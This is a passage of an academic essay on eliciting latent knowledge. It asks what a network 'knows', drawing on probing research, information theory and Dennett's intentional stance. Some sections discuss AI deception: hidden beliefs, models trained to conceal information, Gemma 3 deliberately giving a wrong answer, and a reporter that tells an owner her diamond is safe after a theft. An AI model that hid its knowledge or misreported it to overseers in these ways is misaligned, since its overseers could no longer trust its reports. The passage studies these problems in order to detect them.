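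Claude Shannon's standard measure of information ignores this difficulty because it measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another for somebody who can do any amount of computation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this has an awkward consequence for BERT, an early language model, whose internal state must then contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Computation cannot add information in Shannon's sense, and BERT almost certainly gives every sentence its own distinct internal state, so no information is lost either.

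The same reasoning applies to the SmartVault. The predictor computes its internal state from the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, so its state cannot contain more Shannon information about the diamond than they do. The owner has both, so by this standard she already knows everything the predictor knows, and there is nothing to elicit.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. It starts with a class V of permitted decoders. Each decoder sees X (here, the network's state) and gives a probability for each possible value of Y (the answer to the question). It then pays a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. A decoder that says 50% pays one bit, and one that is certain and right pays nothing. H_V(Y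 | X) is the lowest average penalty that decoders in V can achieve or approach when they see X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest when they see nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon's measure. With a smaller class, computation can create usable information. For example, if V contains only ordinary language-processing programs, an encrypted message carries almost no usable information about its topic, but the decrypted message carries a good deal. The predictor can therefore have usable information that the owner lacks, because its computation may turn the footage into a form that a simple decoder can read. Computation can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network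 that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear way may contain plenty of information about it but very little that is usable.

A small example shows how much depends on V. Suppose a prankster sometimes rigs the vault's camera to show the opposite of the truth. The predictor's state contains two bits, A and B. A is 1 if the footage shows a diamond, and B is 1 if the prankster has rigged the camera. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. The diamond is present (Y = 1) if exactly one bit is 1, so Y = A XOR B.

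| A (footage shows a diamond) | B (camera rigged) | Y (diamond present) | AB | A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear decoder computes a score c + aA + bB and converts it into a probability that the diamond is present, which rises with the score. Its scores in the four rows are c, c + a, c + b and c + a + b. It needs low scores in the first and last rows and high scores in the middle two, but the first and last scores always have the same sum as the middle two. Any gain in some rows therefore comes with at least as large a loss in the others. The decoder can do no better than predict 50% every time, which is also the best it could do without seeing A and B, so it gets 0 bits of usable information.

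If the decoder can also use the product AB, it can compute A + B − 2AB, which equals Y in every row. Its penalty can then come as close to zero as we like, and it gets 1 bit. A decoder from an intermediate class, which only checks whether A + B is at least 1 and then outputs a confidence, gets about 0.31 bits. The predictor's state is the same in all three cases.

### Control tasks

Researchers who use probes had already met this problem in practice. A probe might accurately label words as nouns or verbs because the network represents grammar, or because the probe learned grammar from its own training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell these apart. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be type 17. Nothing in the network's training would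 lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, another early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
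| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger neural-network probe could have got much of its accuracy from memorising words. Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network being probed. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang concluded that it is an open question which layer better represents parts of speech.

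Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction that control tasks rely on, between a probe that learns the task and a state that encodes the answer. If the aim is to measure how much information a state contains, they argued, there is no such difference, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people learn words by memorising them. But they had already shown that the most accurate possible probe would recover only information that was in the original sentence. They accepted that researchers who prefer simple probes probably want to know how *easy* the information is to extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease. The only attempt they knew of was possibly that of Xu and colleagues. Counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because even a network with one hidden layer can approximate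 practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

Other researchers have found problems with control tasks or proposed alternatives. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random labels, so it seemed the least selective of those tested, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that choosing labels at random ensures a network's state contains no information about them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly it lets someone send the labels to a person who already has the network's states, so the score reflects the effort of extraction as well as the accuracy.

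*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, would lead to a right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than position, but it does not establish how powerful a probe should be.

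*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". If so, it is odd that the same layer of ELMo has a selectivity of 26.0 with one probe and 4.5 with another. Always using linear probes would remove the discrepancy, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a linear probe can miss structure that is there, and describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammar more accurately in several languages. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) says that the probing literature never settled how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

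### Demski's three levels

Demski approached the same problem through ELK. He proposed three definitions of what a predictor knows, numbered from 3 (the most generous) to 1 (the strictest).

At level three, the predictor knows anything that someone could infer from its activity. Demski thought this demanded far too much. If the predictor knows how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to know how they will fall, even if the predictor never worked it out.

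At level two, a predictor knows something if a computationally close version of the predictor could report it. Demski's provisional definition, *L-knowledge*, uses a program that receives a full record of the predictor's computation and returns two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can settle the question in this case, and if it can, the second gives the answer. The predictor L-knows the answer when the first bit is yes and K + log T < L, where K is the program's length in bits and T is the number of steps it runs.

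Suppose that the lowest-scoring program for finding out whether the diamond is present is 40 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. Its score is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, or 40 + 20 = 60. The predictor therefore knows whether the diamond is present if L = 61, but not if L = 59. Someone has to choose both L and how to weigh running time against length. Under Demski's formula, taking a thousand times as long to run adds only about ten bits to a program's score.

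Under this measure, codebreaking adds surprisingly little to the total. If the predictor's record is encrypted with a 128-bit key, a program could include the key, which adds 128 bits to its length. It could instead try every key, which multiplies its running time by 2¹²⁸ and so adds 128 to the logarithm. Either way, the total rises from 60 to a little over 188. But a direct translator for a predictor with very unfamiliar concepts could easily be thousands of bits long. Any L high enough to admit such a translator would also admit the codebreaker, so the definition does not reliably exclude the encrypted book.

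Demski worried more about trivial programs. One very short program always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", and one of them must be right about the diamond today. The first bit is meant to prevent this, since a program has to be right in every case it claims to settle. But a program could claim to settle only today's case and have the right answer built in. Picking out one situation from 2⁵⁰ takes roughly 50 bits, so such a program might score 58. With L = 61, the predictor would count as knowing the answer to every yes-or-no question about today, including how a coin landed in another country.

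He thought it safe to count too much as knowledge. If everything the predictor really knows is also L-knowledge, a reporter that stated all the L-knowledge would tell the owner everything the predictor knows, plus some truths it doesn't know, which she would have no reason to object to. However, Demski was not sure that real knowledge is always L-knowledge, because a program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count. He also noted that a translation could take little compute to run but be intractable to find.

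I think he is right that overcounting is safe, but it can also make the reporter impossible to build. Nothing in the predictor's state reveals how the coin landed, so engineers required to build a reporter for all L-knowledge would fail for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

At level one, the predictor must also know that it knows. Demski imagines believing that water consists of tiny demons while making all the predictions a chemist would make. A computationally close version of him could give the chemist's answers, but he might not know this. He suggests that deceiving people requires knowing that one could tell them the truth, so eliciting only this kind of knowledge might be enough to prevent deception. It might also make the correct translation easier to find. He had no idea how to formalise level one.

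### A relation with three places

The sceptic concludes that "the network knows whether the diamond is present" is incomplete, like "Leeds is to the north". The complete statement has three places, for a network, a question and a class of decoders. The argument runs as follows:

1. A network knows an answer only if its state contains the answer in a form that is easy enough to extract. Otherwise the encrypted book would count.
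2. Information is easy or hard to extract only relative to a class of decoders, as the XOR example shows.
3. Nothing about the network determines which class is the right one.
4. So there is no fact about what a network knows until someone chooses a class.

Some researchers already write as though what a network knows depends partly on who reads it. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge "relative to a scoring method", and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative" version of Shannon information. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure makes the assumptions about the decoder explicit.

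One reply is that relative facts are still facts. A car's speed depends on the reference frame, but once we specify that we mean its speed relative to the road, there is a right answer. Similarly, once the owner specifies a class of decoders, there is a right answer about how much usable information the predictor's state contains.

Different classes of decoders also give the same result for many facts. If a linear decoder can reliably detect whether the diamond is present, so can any broader class that includes it. A fact that even the weakest decoders can extract therefore counts as known under nearly any choice of class, and looks like a clear case of latent knowledge.

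But anyone who knows a car's velocity relative to the road, and the road's relative to a train, can calculate the car's velocity relative to the train. There is no similar conversion between decoders. In the XOR example, a linear decoder gets 0 bits about whether the diamond is present, and it would also get 0 bits about a coin toss unrelated to the vault. Letting the decoder use the product AB gives it a full bit about the diamond and still nothing about the coin toss, a difference that couldn't be predicted from the linear results.

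The officer also has an obvious reason to choose the road. The owner's most natural choice would be the decoders that her engineers can build, but then the predictor would come to know more whenever they bought a faster computer, even though the predictor had not changed. To reply this way is to accept the sceptic's conclusion and argue that it is harmless, which depends on whether somebody can give a good reason for choosing one class of decoders over another.

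### The model as its own decoder

A more ambitious reply is to deny the third premise. Every layer after the first reads the output of earlier layers, so the later layers already act as a decoder for the earlier ones. On this view, information counts as knowledge only if the network uses it. This is close to Christiano's requirement, also found in the informal criteria, that the information must lower the model's loss.

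This handles the encrypted book well. A predictor that stores the book but never decrypts it makes the same forecasts as it would if the pages were gibberish, so it does not know what the book says. In the XOR example, the answer depends on whether the predictor ever combines A and B to make a forecast, for example because a guard will run in if the diamond is missing. Christiano also saw some hope that, if knowledge is only what the predictor uses, the reporter need not be much more complex than the part of the predictor that uses it, plus an allowance for the complexity of human concepts. This would give engineers a non-arbitrary limit on the reporter's complexity.

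To test whether a network uses some information, researchers take part of its internal state from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as it should. They must first decide which part of the state represents the variable they care about, which they do with a mapping between the network's state and the steps of a simple algorithm. Sutter and colleagues show that the test therefore still depends on the choice of decoder. They proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions *any* algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto *any* network that performs the task.

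They also found such mappings in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. In one test, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to say who gets it. Only the two larger of the four model sizes they tried learned to do this. Yet with a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before any training, when their weights were random and they did not know who gets the mango.

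Linear mappings did better at telling these models apart, coming close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear mappings but say they cannot formally justify doing so. Another possible safeguard is to require a mapping to work on new data. A nonlinear mapping they tested did poorly on names absent from its training data. The requirement seems reasonable, but someone has to decide how different the new data should be.

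None of this refutes the causal reply. Whether changing a pattern of activity changes the forecast is a fact about the network that can be established without a decoder. But it is difficult to say that the pattern represents the diamond rather than something else, even when the competing interpretations are equally easy to compute.

Information that a model holds but does not use is a harder case. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a probe could pick out some right answers that the models never produced. On the causal view, the models apparently don't know these answers, since the information did so little to help them answer. But someone with a probe could still use it. The models' default answers were right 21% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 24% when the probe chose from 1,000 sampled answers, and to 32% when the researchers made sure that the right answer was among the options.

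A defender could say that the models do use this information, but for other tasks. The models were better at judging whether a proposed answer was correct than at producing one, so perhaps the same internal activity helps with judging and not with producing. Gekhman and colleagues measured what a probe could read rather than what the models did with it, so their results don't settle this. If the defender is right, whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task. The relation would still have three places, with a task replacing the decoders. That would be some progress, because training does at least fix the predictor's task, which is to forecast footage.

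The owner, however, cares about the diamond, not about forecasting footage. Demski describes a burglar who steals the diamond using an undetectable trick on the sensors. The AI understands what is happening but ignores it because its reward doesn't depend on it. A predictor might similarly keep tracking the diamond because its location affects the footage in almost every other scene. Once the burglar has permanently fooled the camera, this information no longer improves the forecast, so on the causal view the predictor does not know that the diamond is gone. A reporter could therefore meet the causal standard perfectly and still tell the owner that her diamond was safe, whereas a standard that counts too much as knowledge would at least have required the reporter to mention the theft.

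## Knowledge as an attribution that helps us predict behaviour

All of these definitions locate knowledge inside the network. But people credited one another with knowledge long before anyone could examine a brain, by working out what would make sense of others' behaviour. On one influential view, a system believes something if attributing that belief to it is a good way to predict what it will do, and nobody has to find the belief inside it.

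### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view for belief rather than knowledge, but ELK arguably needs only true belief. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* relies on what an object is made of and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. The *design stance* relies on what an object is designed to do, so the owner of an alarm clock can expect it to ring at the time she set without knowing whether it contains springs or microchips. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the object as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

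A chess program's opponent could hardly predict its next move from its circuitry. But she can predict that it won't take her knight if she assumes it knows that doing so would eventually lose it a rook, and that it wants to avoid this. She often can't predict the exact move this way, but perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, and she can rule out the rest.

Dennett claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. On his view, a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. This is a form of *interpretivism*, the view that to have a belief is to be well described by an interpretation that ascribes it.

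An obvious objection is that this view attributes beliefs to too many things. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, so attributing them didn't improve our ability to predict its behaviour.

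The thermostat is a harder case because it has no concept of heat. We can predict when it will turn off the boiler by saying that it does so when it comes to believe the room is warm enough, but the same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, until in practice only one interpretation of its internal states fits. He is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat.

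*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test: we should attribute beliefs only when they explain a range of behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide some" does. The ordinary thermostat probably doesn't need beliefs, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

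Another worry is that whether something has beliefs would depend on who is observing it. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it, and Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might understand people equally well. If they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, he might seem to have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real, because the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it predicts behaviour successfully is an objective fact.

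### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody can find one by cutting an object open, but an engineer needs it to predict whether a lorry will tip over.

He also proposed that a pattern is real if the data can be described accurately in fewer bits than it takes to list every element. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a rectangle of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a shorter description could give a rule for printing the bars and then list the dots that break the rule.

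To see how this works, suppose the rule takes 50 bits to state and a faulty printer flips some of the dots at random. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine exceptions takes about 90. A more compact code for the exceptions does better:

| Dots flipped | Rule plus a list of exceptions | Rule plus the most compact code for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 bits | about 120 bits |
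| 10% | 950 bits | about 470 bits |
| 25% | 2,300 bits | about 780 bits |
| 50% | 4,550 bits | about 950 bits |

By Dennett's test, the bars are still there when the printer flips 25% of the dots, because a description shorter than 900 bits exists "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars are gone when it flips 50%. Someone who could only list the exceptions to the bars would wrongly conclude that they disappear at 10%. Similarly, a belief can be real even if the believer sometimes forgets it or acts irrationally.

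This seems to make belief independent of the choice of decoder, but it also brings back the problem of the encrypted book. If someone scrambled a very large picture of bars with a 128-bit key, the result would look random. But the rule for the bars, the key and the unscrambling program would together still be much shorter than the picture, so the pattern would count as real. Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, which might exclude this case, but then we have to specify who could recognise it and with how much computation.

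### What each view leaves for a reporter

Dennett placed his "mild realism" between the views of philosophers who deny that beliefs exist, such as Paul Churchland, and those who think beliefs are structures in the brain, such as Jerry Fodor. What a reporter has to do to elicit a network's knowledge depends a good deal on which of these views is right.

Beliefs might be useful fictions, like centres of gravity. Peter Smith, reviewing Dennett's work, said that the Earth and the Moon don't strictly attract each other as two single points, but pretending they do makes the calculation simpler. If beliefs are like this, a reporter can still be right or wrong about the diamond, but it can't fail to report what the predictor really knew, because the predictor didn't really know anything.

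Fodor, a representationalist, thought the stored sentences were written in the brain's own "language of thought". This view is the most convenient for ELK, because a direct translator would find the predictor's sentence about the diamond and translate it into English. The sentence would be there whatever the predictor's output looked like. But on this view, a network might forecast thefts perfectly without containing any such sentences, and it would then know nothing about thefts.

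If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, there may be no internal item for the reporter to read. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent could learn to expect them, yet the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. A more extreme example is a program that looks up stored answers in an enormous table. Some of its answers might look like lies, but they would be stored in the same way as the rest.

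This is a bigger problem for a linear probe, which reads one internal state at a time, than for ELK as a whole. A reporter could in principle run the predictor on many variations of a plan and work out which beliefs best explain the forecasts. That would take a lot of compute, and engineers would still have to train the reporter to look for the right pattern.

The lookup table is also not a realistic worry. Smith and colleagues point out that storing GPT-3's response to every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real networks have to produce their behaviour with much less machinery, and Dennett himself thought that versatile behaviour severely constrains what a believer can be like inside. So his view allows that there may be nothing to read off inside a network, but doesn't make this likely.

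### What it would take for a language model to believe something

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's argument that people should not describe current language models as having beliefs or knowledge. Shanahan has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The actor playing Romeo knows that Juliet is alive, though Romeo believes she is dead. If a chatbot is like the actor, its lines are evidence of what the character believes, and a reporter that repeated them would be eliciting the character's beliefs instead of the chatbot's.

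Chalmers is more willing to talk about beliefs. He wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that a war has broken out or wanting one to break out. Finding the concept "war" active inside a system isn't enough to tell whether the system believes there is a war or is trying to start one. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. The log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

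Theories of mental content mostly explain what an internal state represents by the information it carries and by its use, meaning what it leads the system to do. For example, if a unit in the network usually becomes active when the input shows a cat, that information suggests the unit represents cats. Most researchers doubt that either information or use is enough alone, and theories increasingly combine them. Chalmers also thinks it is probably part of what "belief" and "desire" mean that a system acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires.

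He describes a network trained on the board game Othello that does well on both counts. Probes could detect from its internal activity whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers changed that activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Editing a language model to "believe" that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome worked less well. The edited model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not produce the name "Eiffel Tower" when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome.

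Chalmers introduces *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a language of thought or even a mind. A thermostat can have them if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This avoids the argument about whether AI systems really have beliefs. His account also lets interpreters use every fact about a system's computation, whereas Dennett relied on behaviour.

However, Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a system which attitudes. Probes also need labelled examples, which are easy to get for tiles on a board but, as with the SmartVault, much harder to get in realistic cases. Chalmers finds it hard to say whether a language model's attitudes are about the world or mainly about words, and one could equally ask whether the predictor's attitudes are about the vault or only about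 footage. The planner also runs the predictor on many plans that nobody will carry out, so the predictor could at most believe that the diamond *would* be gone if someone followed the plan.

### Labelling what a model believes

Researchers who build deception detectors already have to say what particular models believe. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody can properly test such a detector without examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. A false answer may be a lie, a mistake or a reflex. They compare reflexes to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without any thought about what the predators will believe. To call an answer deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believed and was trying to achieve.

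Role-play makes this difficult. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of AI honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and adrenaline. MASK would count this as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the scenario. But a novelist who writes a lying character is not lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether the MASK scenarios looked like real instructions, the newer and larger ones mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer had written them. Smith and colleagues concede that asking the question may have made the models suspicious.

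In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They then found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, whereas after a MASK scenario it almost always gave its real name once they told it to stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. They conclude that the original instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training the detector on an honest mistake.

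Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty in Dennett's terms. We can predict what an agent will do from what it believes and wants, and we can infer what it believes from what it wants and does. We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, but we often know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model. For example, when a user said that the correct answer to a question about viruses would help him build a bioweapon, Gemma 3 picked a wrong answer. It may have been lying to stop him, or it may have been trying to refuse while obeying an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often went on to tell him that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, which a liar would not normally do.

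Training a model to hold a known belief doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to check whether the training worked. The paper considers AI agents more promising, because their actions can contradict what they say. When a chatbot only talks, an observer has little reason to trust one of its statements over another.

### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

The intentional stance can work very well when nobody has asked a model to play a part. Smolin and Wilder found that one number could predict how a capable model would respond to 16 requests about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models assessed whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

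Three requests asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, the model might have to:

- screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%;
- decide whether to screen him when missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person; or
- accept or decline a bet that wins four points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't.

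If p is the chance of disease, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. A consistent decision-maker who cares only about the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model had a degree of belief z between 0 and 1 about each case, and that its chance of saying yes to a given request followed the formula

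logit(chance of yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)) and β is positive. They estimated α and β separately for each request. The simplicity of the formula matters. A single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers, much as an arbitrarily complex mapping can find any algorithm in any network. Here a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely.

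They then inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The results were much worse for weaker models, which were often less likely to say yes when the request mentioned a bet.

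The method even worked on unfamiliar requests. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula to two areas and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two ways of describing a decision and tested it on another. For the best models, it still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. The formula was predicting answers that nobody already knew, which the lectern interpretation could not do.

The paper concludes that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, but not necessarily "early" ones. "Early" seems to mean the weaker models in the sample, though elsewhere the paper suggests that these too have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. The beliefs also seem to be partly specific to a conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, the reasoning they produced each time accounted for about half the variation in the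 probabilities they then gave.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models really believe anything. They leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they studied only one-off decisions.

For ELK, the more important limitation is that the models had no particular reason to mislead anyone. The scale of z is tied to the model's stated probability. If a model consistently acted as though a sick patient were healthy, z would reflect the pretence. One check might catch a model that pretended carelessly. It tested whether, among patients with the same z, those the model chose to screen were more likely to be ill, which would mean that its decisions drew on information missing from z. For highly capable models this effect was small, on average below 5% on the study's relative measure. But the check could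 not detect knowledge that influenced no decision.

### A liar and a forecaster

Even if knowledge is only a way of predicting behaviour, a model could still know something that its answers contradict. Suppose a student gets every question wrong on a 40-question test with four options per question. Someone guessing would get about ten right, and would get none right only about once in 100,000 tests. We can predict her score much better by supposing that she knows the answers and wants to fail. We can also predict that she will do well if offered a prize for a high score.

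The same reasoning applies to a model that gives false answers on purpose. Its answers are only part of its behaviour, and the rest may make sense only if it believes something other than what it says. Smith and colleagues mention models that researchers trained to act on a belief about the user's gender without revealing it. So even if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, a model can have hidden knowledge, as long as that knowledge affects what it does.

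The SmartVault predictor is different because it isn't lying about the footage, which really will show a diamond. Dennett's method is also harder to apply, because he tells us to attribute to a system the truths relevant to its interests, and the predictor has no obvious interests. We could say it wants to make accurate forecasts, since training rewarded it for them. Smith and colleagues doubt that reducing training loss is a goal in the psychological sense, and compare calling it one to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes.

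The intentional stance may not require the predictor to have a real goal. Suppose the owner runs a test in which she knows that a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. She adds a step to the plan in which somebody knocks the screen over. The predictor should now forecast an empty pedestal if it has kept track of the theft, and a diamond if it has only learned that cameras pointed at the pedestal show diamonds. If it forecasts an empty pedestal, then crediting it with knowledge of the theft has let her predict something about its behaviour that she didn't already know, without having to decide whether it wants anything.

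This works only if some further step would reveal the theft, and none would if the burglar has fooled the camera permanently, as in Demski's example. Two predictors could then make identical forecasts for every plan, even though one keeps track of the diamond to the burglar's house and the other stops once the diamond can no longer affect the footage. An observer who relies on behaviour would have no grounds for saying that only one of them knows where the diamond is. She might say that both know, because "it keeps track of objects" is a simpler description than one with an exception for objects that will never be seen again. But then she would be crediting the second predictor with knowing something it never worked out.

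Someone who followed Chalmers could look inside and find the difference. The first predictor has an internal state that carries information about where the diamond is, but it does not use that state to forecast the footage. A thief's accomplice with the same information would use it when he went to collect his share.

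## When several readings of the same network fit equally well

That internal state is a list of numbers, and an observer has to interpret them to call the state a record of where the diamond is. Some philosophers think interpretation always involves indeterminacy, meaning that the facts never fully settle which interpretation is right, as in the case of the band that split in two.

### Rabbits and eggs

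In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate the speaker's word for "same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", then "undetached rabbit part" still fits the speaker's answers. Quine concluded that translators could write incompatible manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, with no further fact about which manual is correct.

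Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion using logic. Suppose we reinterpret "the diamond" to refer to a particular egg in the owner's fridge, and "is in the vault" to apply to the egg exactly when the diamond is in the vault. "The diamond is in the vault" is now about an egg, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. If we adjust every other word to match, every sentence in the language keeps its truth value.

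The owner of the SmartVault could accept this ambiguity, because her reporter still answers "no" when the diamond is gone, even if its word "diamond" refers to an egg or to undetached diamond parts.

Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* is more worrying for her. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. Putnam argued that if the world contains enough objects, we can build such an interpretation out of them, however the world is arranged. So if we may choose the meanings afterwards, almost any consistent set of sentences comes out true, including those of somebody fooled by a fake video.

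A toy predictor shows how the problem could arise in training. It has two internal units, u and v, and forecasts footage of a diamond whenever v is on.

| Night | u | v | People's label | Reading 1: "u on" means the diamond is there | Reading 2: "v on" means the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | on | on | there | there | there |
| Clumsy theft | off | off | gone | gone | gone |
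| Theft behind a good screen | off | on | none | gone | there |

Both readings fit every training answer, but they contradict each other about the night in question. This is not yet indeterminacy in Quine's sense, because the training answers are only some of the facts. An engineer could find, for example, that v controls the forecast directly. The sceptic has to show that some such conflict would remain even if the engineer knew everything about the network.

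### Cheap truth

An essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, applied Putnam's argument to ELK. It treats training as a search for an interpretation of the predictor that makes the teacher's answers true. The essay supposes that engineers can guarantee an "honest" reporter, which maps human words onto parts of the predictor and never alters the resulting verdicts. Even this reporter could learn the wrong mapping. Someone who learns French from paired sentences gets evidence from both languages, but the predictor gives the reporter no signal that it has been misinterpreted.

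Some wrong mappings would be scrambled, and might connect "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. The essayist expects more training data to eliminate many of these, since few things in the world have exactly the same structure. It is harder to eliminate a reporter that makes up its interpretation as it goes along, which the essay calls a "Gödelizer". A Gödelizer works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes the answer true. On the third night in the table, it would predict that the owner will say "there", find that v is on, and take "there" to mean that v is on. If both units had been off, it could have taken "there" to mean that u was off.

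The essay concludes that ELK reduces to one of two other projects. Engineers who want reporters to state the truth about the vault, whatever the predictor believes, are trying to automate science. Those who only want to know what the predictor believes are trying to automate *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The essayist prefers the second project and suggests training the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, first on small pieces of the network and then on larger ones.

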